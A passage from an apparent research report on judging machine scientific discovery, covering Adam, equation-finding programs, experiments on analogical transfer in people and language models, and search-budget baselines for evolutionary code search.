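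Swanson later reported that researchers at Albany Medical College had run a controlled trial with 32 Raynaud's patients. They concluded that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure and delay the onset of vasospasm". The trial was small and the conclusion cautious, but Swanson had made the prediction before the result existed, so neither he nor his method could have drawn on it. BACON's rediscoveries could not provide this kind of evidence. But one success doesn't show how many equally plausible chains would have failed in a trial.

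In *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications*, Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues (2013) recovered the links semi-automatically, using statements extracted from the medical literature and structured background knowledge. Their work confirms that software can find the connections Swanson found by hand. But they knew which hypothesis they wanted to recover, which made the task much easier than starting from Raynaud's syndrome and picking fish oil out of everything else.

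### Adam and the pendulum program

An April 2009 issue of *Science* carried reports on two discovery systems. One was Adam, a laboratory robot from Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University, which looked for the genes that encode "orphan" enzymes in yeast. Biologists believed these enzymes existed but did not know which genes encoded them.

Adam's software combined a logical model of yeast metabolism with biological databases to suggest which gene encodes an enzyme. It then predicted how a yeast strain without that gene would grow on certain nutrients, and the robot grew the strain and measured its growth. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. The model covered roughly 1,200 genes, which makes about 15,600 possible pairs of gene and enzyme, so background knowledge had ruled out nearly all of them before the first experiment.

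People had supplied much of that knowledge. The University of Cambridge reports that two of its researchers helped build the model and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions. They also analysed Adam's hypotheses to find out why scientists had missed these genes. After this setup, Adam could run its cycles of hypothesis and experiment with no further intellectual input.

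The experiments supported 12 hypotheses for which there had been no earlier evidence. A search of the literature then showed that six of the other eight already had strong support, so those enzymes were not orphans. Adam had treated them as unsolved because its database was incomplete. King's team reasonably counted these six as a check that the method worked, but they also show how easily a system can mistake a known answer for a new one.

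The other report, Schmidt and Lipson's *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009), describes a program that searched for equations expressing physical laws in measurements of moving springs and pendulums. The program began with random combinations of variables, constants and operations such as multiplication and sine, then repeatedly altered and recombined the best ones. For a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), the search took about 30 hours on 32 processor cores. The program produced a list of about ten equations, and a person chose the final one.

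Schmidt and Lipson wrote that the program had no prior knowledge of physics, and Science News reported that it produced the great equations "from scratch". But Schmidt and Lipson also explained that the result depends on the choice of variables. Given only positions, the program finds the curve the object moves along. Given velocities, it tends to find energy laws, and given accelerations, equations of motion. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, added that the team had already reduced the video to a few variables. The team had also chosen heavy parts and short recordings so that air resistance hardly mattered.

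A more technical criticism concerned the verifier. An equation such as sin²x + cos²x = 1 holds for any data and says nothing about a pendulum, so the program needed a score that would exclude such trivial results. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, examined the published score for systems with more than two variables. For a candidate formula f and two variables x and y, it uses these quantities:

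F_y = ∂f/∂y + (∂f/∂x)(dx/dy)

F_x = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y)(dy/dx)

Here ∂f/∂x is the rate at which f changes with x alone, and dx/dy is the rate at which x changes relative to y in the recorded motion. The score compares F_y/F_x with the measured dx/dy. But multiplying F_x by dx/dy gives F_y, so the ratio equals dx/dy for any f. Every candidate therefore gets a perfect score, and the program would be unable to distinguish a law of nature from nonsense. Hillar and Sommer confirmed this on the team's released data for a simple oscillator.

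They suspected that the program had really used a slightly different score. Their corrected score does find energy laws, but they showed that it encodes a consequence of known mechanics, so the claim that the program used no prior knowledge of physics appears to be false. This encoded knowledge would also explain why the program found one standard description of the double pendulum, the Hamiltonian, but not another, the Lagrangian.

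The amount of physics in the corrected score is debatable. For a system with one coordinate, the score requires only that f stay constant over time, which is what "conserved" means, but it requires more when there are several coordinates. *Science* rejected the comment, and an earlier version, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009), drew a rebuttal. *An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data* avoids this dispute by stating that its program contains a physicist's general knowledge but nothing about any particular system.

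### The argument over revolutionary science

In June 2009 the physicists Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate, and Elihu Abrahams responded with a letter in *Science*. They used Thomas Kuhn's distinction between normal science, which works within accepted theories, and revolutions, which replace those theories. Machines might contribute to normal science, they wrote, but "we see no mechanism by which they could create a Kuhnian revolution". *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from this sentence and proposes what such a mechanism would need.

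Adam's makers replied in August with *Make way for robot scientists* (Byrne, Liakata and colleagues, 2009). They agreed that nobody could yet automate revolutionary science and described Adam's findings as "modest...but not trivial". They objected to the letter's claim that normal science adds little to knowledge, on the grounds that most science is normal. They also argued that a critic's failure to imagine a mechanism does not show that none exists.

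Chess programs had improved by small steps until they reached world championship level, and Byrne and colleagues expected a similar continuum in science, from robots like Adam up to Darwin and Newton. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the rules of chess and the definition of winning never change, whereas a scientific revolution can change what counts as a good answer. However, Anderson and Abrahams gave no reason why a machine could not make such a change. Neither letter proposed an experiment that could decide the matter, and the exchange settled little.

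People still raise this objection. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) calls great scientists "ordinary optimizers of extraordinary optimization problems" and says that formulating the problem is the hard part. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* warns of "hypernormal science", in which predictions within existing models keep improving while the ability to ask new kinds of questions declines.

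Kaiser and colleagues propose criteria that are easier to check. They look for a mathematical theory that makes testable predictions, that scientists can understand, and that changes existing concepts by relating them in a new way. Their example is Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, which changed the meaning of all three terms. On this view, an evaluator can judge the theory without knowing what went on inside the machine, just as scientists judge a colleague's theory without examining the colleague's brain. These criteria help determine whether a machine has produced a revolutionary theory, but not whether it did so by search or by reasoning.

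### Tests that settled something

The most informative tests changed one part of the process and kept the rest the same. Lenat applied AM's editing operations to a different subject, which revealed how much AM had depended on Lisp. Schmidt and Lipson changed the mathematical operations available to their program. It used a shifted sine when cosine was unavailable, and when both functions were unavailable it described the pendulum with a polynomial that approximates a cosine. The program could therefore compensate for missing functions, but it still depended on the variables the team chose.

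Complete reporting of failures was rarer. Adam's makers listed all 20 hypotheses with their statistical results, including two that missed the usual threshold. One of those two was already known to be correct, so Adam's experiments could miss true answers. Nobody could calculate a comparable success rate from the fish oil trial or a list of BACON's rediscoveries.

Critics could check only as much as their access to the materials allowed. Ritchie and Hanna could show that Lenat's account was unclear, but they needed Lenat to explain what the code did. Hillar and Sommer had a published formula and the original measurements, so they could test the formula against the data. Adam's makers went further and recorded its work in a formal language that links each conclusion to the experiments behind it. Aberystwyth University's *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"*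 provides these records as plain text files, so people without a robot can at least check the reasoning.

Giving a system a second problem is a strong test, but its value depends on how much help the system gets. Adam's team also had the robot repeat an earlier robot's experiments on a different part of yeast metabolism, but biologists already knew the answers (*Supporting Online Material*). Schmidt and Lipson started the double pendulum search with terms from the laws of simpler systems, which cut the time from 30–40 hours to 7–8. Earlier discoveries therefore sped up the search, although people had chosen which systems to borrow from.

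Lipson later gave their software, Eureqa, data from a living cell instead of a pendulum. It produced equations describing how the cell worked, but he told Cornell Alumni Magazine that his team had struggled for three years to understand what they meant.

Testing a system on several problems can also show its limits. KEKADA, a program from the same period as BACON's later versions, planned series of experiments in biochemistry and other fields. *Experimentation in Machine Discovery* (1990) reports that tests on different problems established that the program was general and revealed why it would not make a good experimental scientist.

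## Experiments on analogical transfer in people and language models

In a typical experiment on analogical transfer, people read the solution to one problem and then try to solve another that looks different but has the same structure. The experimenters choose the first problem, so they know what participants have read beforehand. An evaluator seldom knows what was in a language model's training data. The most consistent finding is that people can usually apply an analogy once somebody points it out, but often fail to notice it on their own. A model could also be good at applying analogies and poor at noticing them, or the reverse, so an evaluator has to test the two abilities separately.

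### The steps of analogical transfer

An agent that solves the antenna problem with the old ruler puzzle must first retrieve the source, which means recalling the puzzle and noticing that it is relevant. It then maps the source to the target by matching the ruler's marks with antennas and the ruler's length with the track's. It may also have to adapt the solution. If the track were twelve kilometres long and antennas could go only at even-numbered marks, the agent would have to double the ruler's positions from 0, 1, 4 and 6 to 0, 2, 8 and 12. Finally, it checks that the new layout works.

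Researchers divide the process in slightly different ways. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) adds a possible last step, in which the solver extracts the common structure and keeps it for later use. *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) points out that the steps can overlap, since a solver may need to map part of a source before seeing that it is relevant.

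A wrong answer on a transfer problem doesn't show which step failed. Novick and Holyoak (1991) found that people could map the source problem onto the target correctly and still not solve the target, because adapting the source's solution was a major difficulty in itself.

### Structure-mapping theory

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed an influential theory of the mapping step in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). She describes a situation in terms of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. An attribute concerns one object, as in YELLOW(sun), while a relation connects two or more, as in ATTRACTS(sun, planet). A higher-order relation connects other relations, as when the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve around it.

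An analogy pairs each object in the source with one in the target and then carries statements across by three rules:

1. Drop the attributes of objects.
2. Try to keep the relations between objects.
3. Prefer relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. Gentner calls this the systematicity principle.

Gentner's main example is the comparison of an atom to the solar system, with the sun paired with the nucleus and a planet with an electron:

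| Statement about the solar system | Carried over to the atom? |
|---|---|
| YELLOW(sun) | No, because it is an attribute |
| ATTRACTS(sun, planet) | Yes: the nucleus attracts the electron |
| REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun) | Yes: the electron revolves around the nucleus |
| MORE MASSIVE THAN(sun, planet) | Yes: the nucleus is more massive than the electron |
| HOTTER THAN(sun, planet) | No, because it is isolated from the other relations |

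The last two statements have the same form, so the second rule alone can't separate them. But mass, unlike temperature, is part of the system that explains the orbit. If the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet.

The example also shows that the solver has more to do after mapping. Gravity depends on the masses of the two bodies, but the force between an electron and the nucleus depends on their electric charges, so the solver has to change the equation. The solver then has to check the result. In classical physics, an orbiting electron should radiate energy and spiral into the nucleus, and physicists eventually gave up the picture of planet-like orbits.

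A weakness of the theory is that its predictions depend on how someone writes the situation down. Gentner acknowledges that LARGE(x) could be restated as a relation between x and a typical object of its kind, and answers that the description should follow the way people think. Holyoak and Koh instead call a feature structural if changing it affects whether the solution works, and surface otherwise. An evaluator can apply this definition to an agent more easily, because it requires knowledge of the problem but no list of the agent's internal concepts.

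### The radiation problem

The best-known experiments use a medical puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors can't operate on. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, and a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they are strong only where they meet.

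*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) paired this puzzle with a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they contain mines that a large force would set off. The general divides the army into small groups, which advance along different roads and arrive together. The army corresponds to the rays and the fortress to the tumour. The match isn't perfect, since the mines would destroy the army, while the rays would destroy the tissue they pass through.

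In an experiment with 143 students, one group read the fortress story and was told it might give them some hints. In this group, 76% proposed at least part of the medical solution, compared with 8% of students who read no story. A third group read about a general who sends troops down the same roads to stage an impressive parade for a dictator. This general used the same plan to solve a different problem, and only 49% of the group found the medical solution.

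Students who read the fortress story also gave fewer alternative solutions, averaging 1.2 compared with 2.1 for those without a story. Only 2% of the story's readers suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28% of those without a story. Directed reasoning should produce fewer candidates and a better chance of success, as it did here, but a source can also keep a solver from considering other approaches.

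Sometimes the source led people to a bad answer. In another experiment, students first suggested their own ways to capture the fortress. Of those who suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, 42% later proposed spreading the radiation over time, compared with 14% of the others. This treatment fails because the tumour and the healthy tissue still receive the same dose.

To test retrieval, Gick and Holyoak had students memorise three stories, with the fortress story in the middle, in what looked like a memory experiment. They then gave the students the radiation problem and told some of them that one of the stories might help, but not which one or how. Of the 12 students given this hint, 11 found the solution. Only 3 of the 15 without the hint did, and Gick and Holyoak suspected that just one of the three had used the fortress story. Both groups remembered it equally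 well, recalling about 32 and 34 of its 43 parts.

| | No story | Story, no hint | Story and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booklet experiment (1980) | 8% | not tested | 76% |
| Three memorised stories (1980) | not tested | 20% | 92% |
| Typical rates, 1980 and 1983 | about 10% | about 30% | about 75% |

The typical rates come from Holyoak and Koh's summary of this experiment and similar ones. Pedone (2001) notes that retrieving and noticing the source was also a major obstacle when people saw a diagram instead of a story. In *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 experiment and again found that people did significantly better with a hint.

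A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how often people retrieve the source by themselves. Let b be the success rate with no source, U the rate with a source but no hint, and H the rate with a hint. Suppose the hint makes everybody consider the source and has no other effect. Some people would have solved the problem anyway. Of the rest, let r be the fraction who retrieve the source unaided and m the fraction who can use it once they have it. If r and m are independent, then

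U = b + (1 − b) × r × m

H = b + (1 − b) × m

and therefore

r = (U − b) / (H − b)

The typical rates give r = 20/65, or about 31%. The experiment with memorised stories gives about 12%, if b is again 10%. The groups were small and the assumptions are crude, but most of the failures were clearly failures of retrieval.

### Comparing two stories

In 1983 Gick and Holyoak had people read two stories with the same solution and describe how they were similar. One story was about the fortress, and the other was about a fire chief whose helpers surround a blaze and all throw their buckets of water at once. People who compared the two stories solved the radiation problem significantly more often than people who had read only one relevant story, both before and after a hint.

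The benefit before the hint seems to come from comparing the examples rather than just having two of them. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, gave both stories to two groups of 19 students but had only one group compare them. Before a hint, 47% of that group found the solution, against 16% of the other. After the hint, the totals were 68% and 74%. With b at 10%, the formula above gives an unaided retrieval rate of about 64% with a comparison and 9% without one. Comparing the stories therefore made people much more likely to think of them but didn't improve their ability to use them.

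This advantage was easily lost. In a second experiment, students spent about half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire between the stories and the problem, and some also waited a week. Between 6% and 11% then found the solution without a hint, about as many as would be expected if they had read no stories. With the hint, the total who found it was 65% on the same day and 42% after a week.

Catrambone and Holyoak restored some of the unaided transfer, even after a week, by combining three changes. They used three stories, asked detailed questions that directed people to the relevant parts, and reworded the radiation problem to emphasise a feature it shared with the stories. The rewording partly gives the answer away. Someone writing a prompt for an agent can accidentally do the same by describing the problem in terms that suit a solution they already have in mind.

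Comparing two cases can also help people recall things they learned long before. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving Inert Knowledge*, studied 124 management consultants who averaged about 15 years of work experience. All read two cases of a contingent contract, an agreement whose terms depend on a future event. About half compared the cases, and the rest studied them one at a time. They then tried to recall an example of the same principle, preferably from their own careers. Of the 64 who compared the cases, 35 gave a fully correct example, against 21 of the 60 who studied them separately. In a later practice negotiation, 59% of the pairs in the comparison group used a contingent contract, against 33% in the other group.

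The consultants had these memories before the experiment, so the comparison must have changed how they searched them. An agent that abstracts a problem before looking for similar ones might benefit in the same way, but experiments on people can't establish that.

### What brings a source to mind

Holyoak and Koh showed that people do retrieve sources unaided when source and target look alike. They tested psychology students, some of whom had a textbook that explained the radiation problem and its solution. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, these students took part in a seemingly unrelated experiment and read about an expensive lightbulb with a broken filament. A strong laser could repair the filament but would shatter the glass. With no hint, 81% proposed using several weak lasers, compared with 10% of students whose textbooks left out the radiation problem.

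Lasers and X-rays are obviously similar, so a second experiment varied the surface and the structure separately. Everyone read a solved version of the lightbulb story and then tried the radiation problem. Some versions replaced the lasers with ultrasound, which changes only the surface. Others replaced the fragile glass with a different obstacle, that no single machine was powerful enough. This changes the structure, because the beams no longer need to come from different directions to protect anything. The last column of the table applies the formula for r, again with b at 10%:

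| Version of the story | Solved before hint | Solved in total | Estimated unaided retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser, fragile glass | 69% | 75% | 91% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% | 39% |
| Laser, weak machines | 33% | 60% | 46% |
| Ultrasound, weak machines | 13% | 47% | 8% |

Each group had only 15 or 16 people, so the estimates are rough, but the pattern is clear. Switching from lasers to ultrasound greatly reduced success before the hint but barely changed total success. Changing the obstacle reduced both.

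Gentner and colleagues used a larger set of stories and found a stronger split between what people remembered and what they judged sound. People read the stories and later received new ones. Some of the new stories had similar characters and events but a different causal plot, and others had the same plot with different characters. People wrote down any earlier story that came to mind, and rated how well conclusions from one story would hold in the other. They mostly remembered stories with similar characters and events, but judged the conclusions sound when the stories shared a causal plot. They could still pick out the stories with matching plots in a recognition test, so they hadn't forgotten them.

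Gentner and colleagues modelled this with a program called MAC/FAC, short for "many are called but few are chosen". Its first stage makes a quick, crude comparison with everything in memory, and its second carefully compares the structure of the few items that pass. Retrieval in this model is therefore a small search, and a useful source that the first stage rejects never reaches the second.

Computers can avoid this problem by testing every source. Holyoak and Koh complained that programs of the time were either given the two situations to compare or searched their whole memory, which they considered psychologically implausible. Such a search is much more plausible for an AI agent, which could try to map hundreds of techniques from other fields to its problem. The finished proof might look like a single inspired analogy even though the agent found it by trying many sources.

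### Experts and working scientists

Most of these experiments used students with no special knowledge of the subject. Laura Novick's 1988 study compared expert and novice mathematicians, who first worked through some problems that were remote analogues of the target problem and others that only looked similar to it. According to Gentner and colleagues, both groups often thought of the misleading problems first, but the experts rejected them faster. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, adds that people get better at retrieving purely structural matches as they gain expertise, perhaps because learning a field's technical terms gives them labels for its structures.

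A more basic objection is that laboratory experiments make people look worse at analogy than they are. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded meetings in molecular biology laboratories in the 1990s and found that the scientists often used analogies. But most of the analogies came from the same organism or a closely related one, and they used distant ones mainly to explain ideas to others. His recordings therefore give little support to the popular picture of discoveries that begin with a comparison to a remote field.

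Isabelle Blanchette and Dunbar also found that people produce many more analogies when making a persuasive argument than when taking a memory test. Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino objected that people in such studies might be inventing analogies rather than remembering them. In 2015 they tested this with popular films their participants had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. According to Gentner, 70% of participants retrieved and used the film when the new situation resembled it on the surface, and 30% did when only the structure matched. People can therefore spontaneously retrieve an analogy by its structure alone, even outside memorised stories, but they retrieve analogies much more often when there is surface similarity too.

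### What counts as far transfer

Researchers call transfer "near" or "far" depending on how different the source and target are, but a pair of problems can differ in several ways at once. In 2002 the psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci proposed a taxonomy with two parts. The first concerns what transfers: the kind of skill, the way performance should change, and how much the person has to remember. In the easiest case people only carry out a known procedure. In harder ones they must also recognise that it applies, or recall it without help. The second part lists six ways in which the context can differ:

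- the field of knowledge;
- the physical setting;
- the time that has passed;
- the purpose, such as schoolwork or everyday life;
- the social setting, such as working alone or in a group;
- the form of the task, such as writing or speaking.

By these standards, the transfer in the fortress experiment is far in one respect, the change of subject from warfare to medicine, and near in most others. People made it in the same room, a few minutes later, as part of the same experiment. When Catrambone and Holyoak added a delay and an unrelated task, unaided transfer disappeared.

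Only part of the taxonomy applies to a language model. Physical setting and elapsed time don't, because a model isn't in a room and its weights don't decay over a week. The form of the task can still change, for example when the source is a program and the target is a proof. The purpose can also change, for example when the source appears in a reference document and the target in a user's request.

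The distance between fields of knowledge is the hardest to judge for a model. For a student, fortress warfare and radiation treatment are far apart because few students know much about both or have seen anyone connect them. A model may have read thousands of documents on each, and a single article connecting them would let it recall the analogy instead of working it out. The students with the right textbook had this advantage, as does any model whose training data includes a psychology textbook. The radiation problem is therefore nearly useless for testing whether a model can find the solution by analogy.

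One could instead define two fields as far apart if no document in the training data linked them, much as Swanson looked for groups of papers that did not cite each other. But developers rarely publish their training data in full, and even a complete list of documents would not reveal a link expressed in unfamiliar words. By this definition, the distance between plane geometry and the number theory used in the unit distance counterexample depends on the model's training data, however far apart the two fields seem.

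### Tests on language models

In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, analogy problems and compared its performance with people's. GPT-3 did well, and they concluded that such models had developed analogical ability without being trained for it. Critics asked whether GPT-3 had found the answers in its training data.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested analogical transfer by changing the alphabet in one type of problem. In the normal version, if *abc* becomes *abd*, then *ijk* should become *ijl*, because the last letter moves forward by one. If the prompt gives a new alphabet in which *l* and *q* have swapped places, the letter after *k* is *q*, so the correct answer is *ijq*. The relation is the same, but familiar letter sequences no longer help. Gentner reports that GPT-3 and its successor GPT-4 did substantially worse than people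 on problems outside the training data.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in 2024 that the altered problems also required the model to count positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models of the time did badly. They showed that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code to do the counting solved such problems. If they are right, the earlier failures came after the mapping, when the model had to carry out the change. Testing the counting separately would help decide this, just as Gick and Holyoak checked that both of their groups remembered the story.

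These models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The dispute is still useful because it shows that a model can succeed from memory or fail because it lacks another skill the task requires, and in either case the result is a poor measure of analogical reasoning.

Later tests use whole stories. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes a 2024 benchmark called ARN, which checks whether a model can tell a deep analogy between stories from a superficial resemblance. Models did well when the analogous stories were also similar on the surface, and struggled when they were not. This resembles the human pattern, except that people in the experiments by Gentner and colleagues mainly had trouble recalling a structural match, and could recognise a sound one when they saw both stories. The models in the ARN tests were given the stories and still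 had trouble.

The most direct recent evidence on transfer between fields comes from *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, in which Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) put solved problems from one reasoning benchmark in a model's prompt before a question from another. The six benchmarks covered school mathematics, several kinds of formal logic, ordering puzzles and questions from a law school admission test. They tested open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and compared each result with the same model's score without examples.

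Larger models gained more from the examples. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, scored about 78% on the ordering puzzles with no examples and 90% after seeing examples of logical proofs. The 4-billion-parameter version often did worse with examples, and in the worst case its score on the same puzzles fell by almost 20 percentage points. Liu and colleagues conclude that only models above a certain size benefit reliably, and that the examples help by repairing the structure of the model's reasoning.

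The second conclusion calls for caution because, in their own results, examples from school mathematics raised the large model's score on the ordering puzzles by 7 to 12 points, nearly as much as the logic examples did. This may be because the two kinds of problem share some structure, or because almost any worked example encourages a model to write out its steps carefully. Testing examples with equally careful steps but an unrelated structure would help separate these explanations.

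The experiment also did not test retrieval. A separate program chose the examples, using shared words or a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, and put them in the prompt. Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether a model can use a source that something else has found. Better sources may also have existed but looked too different for the program to select, a problem people have too.

Analogical prompting comes closer to testing retrieval, because it asks the model to produce a relevant example of its own before solving the problem. *When Models Know More Than They Say* reports that this worked better than ordinary step-by-step prompting, with or without supplied examples, particularly in larger models. The model does find the source itself, but the instruction to look for one is a hint, and the model can answer with a very similar problem from the same field.

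None of these tests matches the condition in which only 20% of Gick and Holyoak's students succeeded, where they had the source story in memory but no prompt to use it. A high score on supplied analogies therefore can't show that a model would have found the analogy by itself. When prompted to use the story, 92% of students succeeded, so anyone who tested them only with the hint would have thought they were excellent analogical reasoners. BACON's critics made a similar point about that program, which was given the right columns of data.

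### Designs an evaluator can borrow

A small test could use the checkerboard puzzle as its source, where counting the colours shows that dominoes can't cover the board. In the target problem, a company wants 31 drivers to serve 62 depots, with each driver taking two depots joined by a road. The map shows, among many other details, that every road joins a hill depot to a coastal one, and that there are 32 hill depots and 30 coastal ones. As with the dominoes, no assignment exists, because each driver would take one depot of each kind and the two kinds aren't equal in number. A current model would probably find this pair easy, but the same designs work with harder ones.

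The evaluator can start with three sets of runs. The first has only the depot problem, the second adds the checkerboard solution in a folder of unrelated documents, and the third also adds a hint that something in the folder may help. Their success rates are b, U and H in the earlier formula. Agents are easier to test than people in one respect, because the evaluator can start each run from the same state, while a person who has had the hint can't be returned to the unhinted state.

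The formula doesn't work if the agent already knows the source. If it succeeds in 85% of runs with no document and 90% with a document and a hint, the five-point difference is too small to divide into retrieval and use. The evaluator can instead leave the document out and compare runs with and without a pointer to the idea, such as "try colouring arguments". If the agent succeeds in 80% of runs with the pointer and 20% without it, it can use the idea but seldom thinks of it, and it retrieved the idea unaided in at most about a quarter of the runs where it could have used it. To test retrieval of a source the agent has never seen, the evaluator has to invent one, for example in a simulated world with altered laws.

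The second comparison is between a near source, such as a solved problem about pairing warehouses, and a far one, such as the checkerboard. If the agent uses only the near source unaided but can use both with a hint, its retrieval depends on surface similarity. If it fails with the far source even after the hint, it has trouble with mapping or adaptation. Holyoak and Koh's table shows the pattern to look for, and their method of changing one feature at a time is better than comparing two completely different sources.

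A misleading surface match tests whether the agent checks what it retrieves. The folder could contain a delivery problem worded almost the same as the target but which, unlike the target, has a full assignment that a standard method finds. An agent that follows the wording will keep looking for an assignment in the target. Brian Ross used this design with students in 1984, as Gentner and colleagues recount. He taught probability principles through stories, then gave test problems with similar storylines. The similarity helped when the earlier story had taught the right principle for the problem and hurt when it had taught a wrong one. An evaluator shouldn't count brief interest in the wrong source as a failure, since the expert mathematicians in Novick's results also showed it before rejecting the source.

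The last design gives the agent a second target with the same structure but different subject matter, such as pairing students for a language exchange when each pair must have one French speaker and one German speaker, and there are more of one than the other. An agent that understood why the depots couldn't work should solve this quickly if it still has its notes from the first problem. For comparison, the evaluator also needs to run agents that start with the second target and have no notes. If the agent with notes needed 200 attempts on the depots and 3 on the language exchange, that suggests transfer only if the agents without notes need many more than 3.

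## Experiments that vary the search budget

An evaluator can test whether a result depended on search by running the agent again with a different search budget. The evaluator keeps the model and task the same and changes either the size of the budget or how the agent allocates it. If an agent finds a proof with 10,000 candidates but never with 100, it needed much of that search. If it succeeds just as often with 100, it didn't need the other 9,900.

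To test a search method, the evaluator also needs a matched-budget baseline, a simpler method with the same resources. Suppose an evolutionary system spends $1,000 and improves a mathematical bound by selecting and recombining earlier programs. The same model might also have found the bound by writing each program from scratch. To find out, the evaluator needs to run the model that way with the same $1,000 budget.

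### Nine bounds at $20 each

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran this comparison on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Google hasn't released AlphaEvolve's code, so they tested ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem, enough for 500 to 800 rounds of ShinkaEvolve.

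They compared it with two baselines. Independent sampling sends the model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without errors, and shows them to the model when asking for the next 20. After ten rounds it starts again from scratch. It selects programs by score only at the end.

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Two of the problems in each count were ties. The table shows four of the nine:

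| Problem | Better result | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Kissing number | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

The Heilbronn problem is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Circle packing means fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The kissing number in 11 dimensions is how many equal spheres can touch a central one.

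The kissing number problem shows why these results need to be read cautiously. People already knew an arrangement of 592 spheres before AlphaEvolve found one of 593, and none of the $20 runs came close to either. This shows that three methods can perform about equally at $20 because all of them are far from a good answer. AlphaEvolve's better result doesn't show that its search method was better, since it probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts. Another reason for caution is that Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem.

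When plain sampling does as well as an elaborate search, more of the credit belongs to the model's proposals and to the people who framed the problem. But the model may have recalled and adapted a standard optimisation routine rather than reasoned its way to good proposals. Like many of AlphaEvolve's candidates, each program could also run its own numerical search, in this case for up to five minutes.

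### Hints and reformulations

Gideoni and colleagues then varied how much advice people put in the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known sum of the radii, a suggestion to put larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and the name of a software package for optimising the radii. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in three out of three runs with this prompt, and in one out of three with a prompt that only described the task.

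Six runs are too few to measure the size of the effect. Even if the hints made no difference, four successes in six runs would be split this way between runs with and without hints one time in five. The baselines provide more informative evidence, because the same expert prompt made both perform slightly worse than the plain one did. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that someone wrote the hints after seeing ShinkaEvolve's mistakes, so the advice suited that system and not the others. A comparison in which each system has its own prompt therefore reflects both the quality of the search and the quality of the advice.

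Changing the mathematical formulation of the uncertainty inequality improved the bound about 20 times as much as search had. The problem asks for a function that, together with its Fourier transform, makes a certain quantity as small as possible. Earlier work built the function from a short sum of polynomials with four adjustable coefficients. The best value before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors and allowed eight coefficients. With these changes, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482 for the same $20.

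The choice of formulation also made problems harder. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines stopped at the same total, 2.514. When different methods reach the same total, the formulation is probably what limits them. People chose the formulation in these experiments, so an account of the discovery that mentions only the agent leaves out the step that helped most.

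### Counting tokens instead of candidates

Dollars are a fair unit for such comparisons, but most papers on evolutionary search measure the budget in candidates. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined how much the conclusions depend on the budget. They ran three evolutionary methods, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks with the same small OpenAI model. Each combination of method and task had 40 independent runs of 200 rounds, for 600 runs in total.

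The ranking of the methods changed with the number of runs. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between cloud servers, EvoX came last when each method had one run and first when each had 40. The best way to divide the budget also depended on the method. With a tenth of the budget on PRISM, a task about serving language models efficiently, EvoX did best with four long runs and OpenEvolve with 36 short ones. A comparison based on one run per method can therefore easily rank the wrong method first.

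A month later, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, reanalyzed the logs of 600 runs and counted the tokens in every model call. An evolutionary candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Evolutionary candidates use more because their prompts contain the current program and some of the earlier ones. Comparing the two methods at equal numbers of candidates therefore gives evolution roughly six times the token budget of its baseline.

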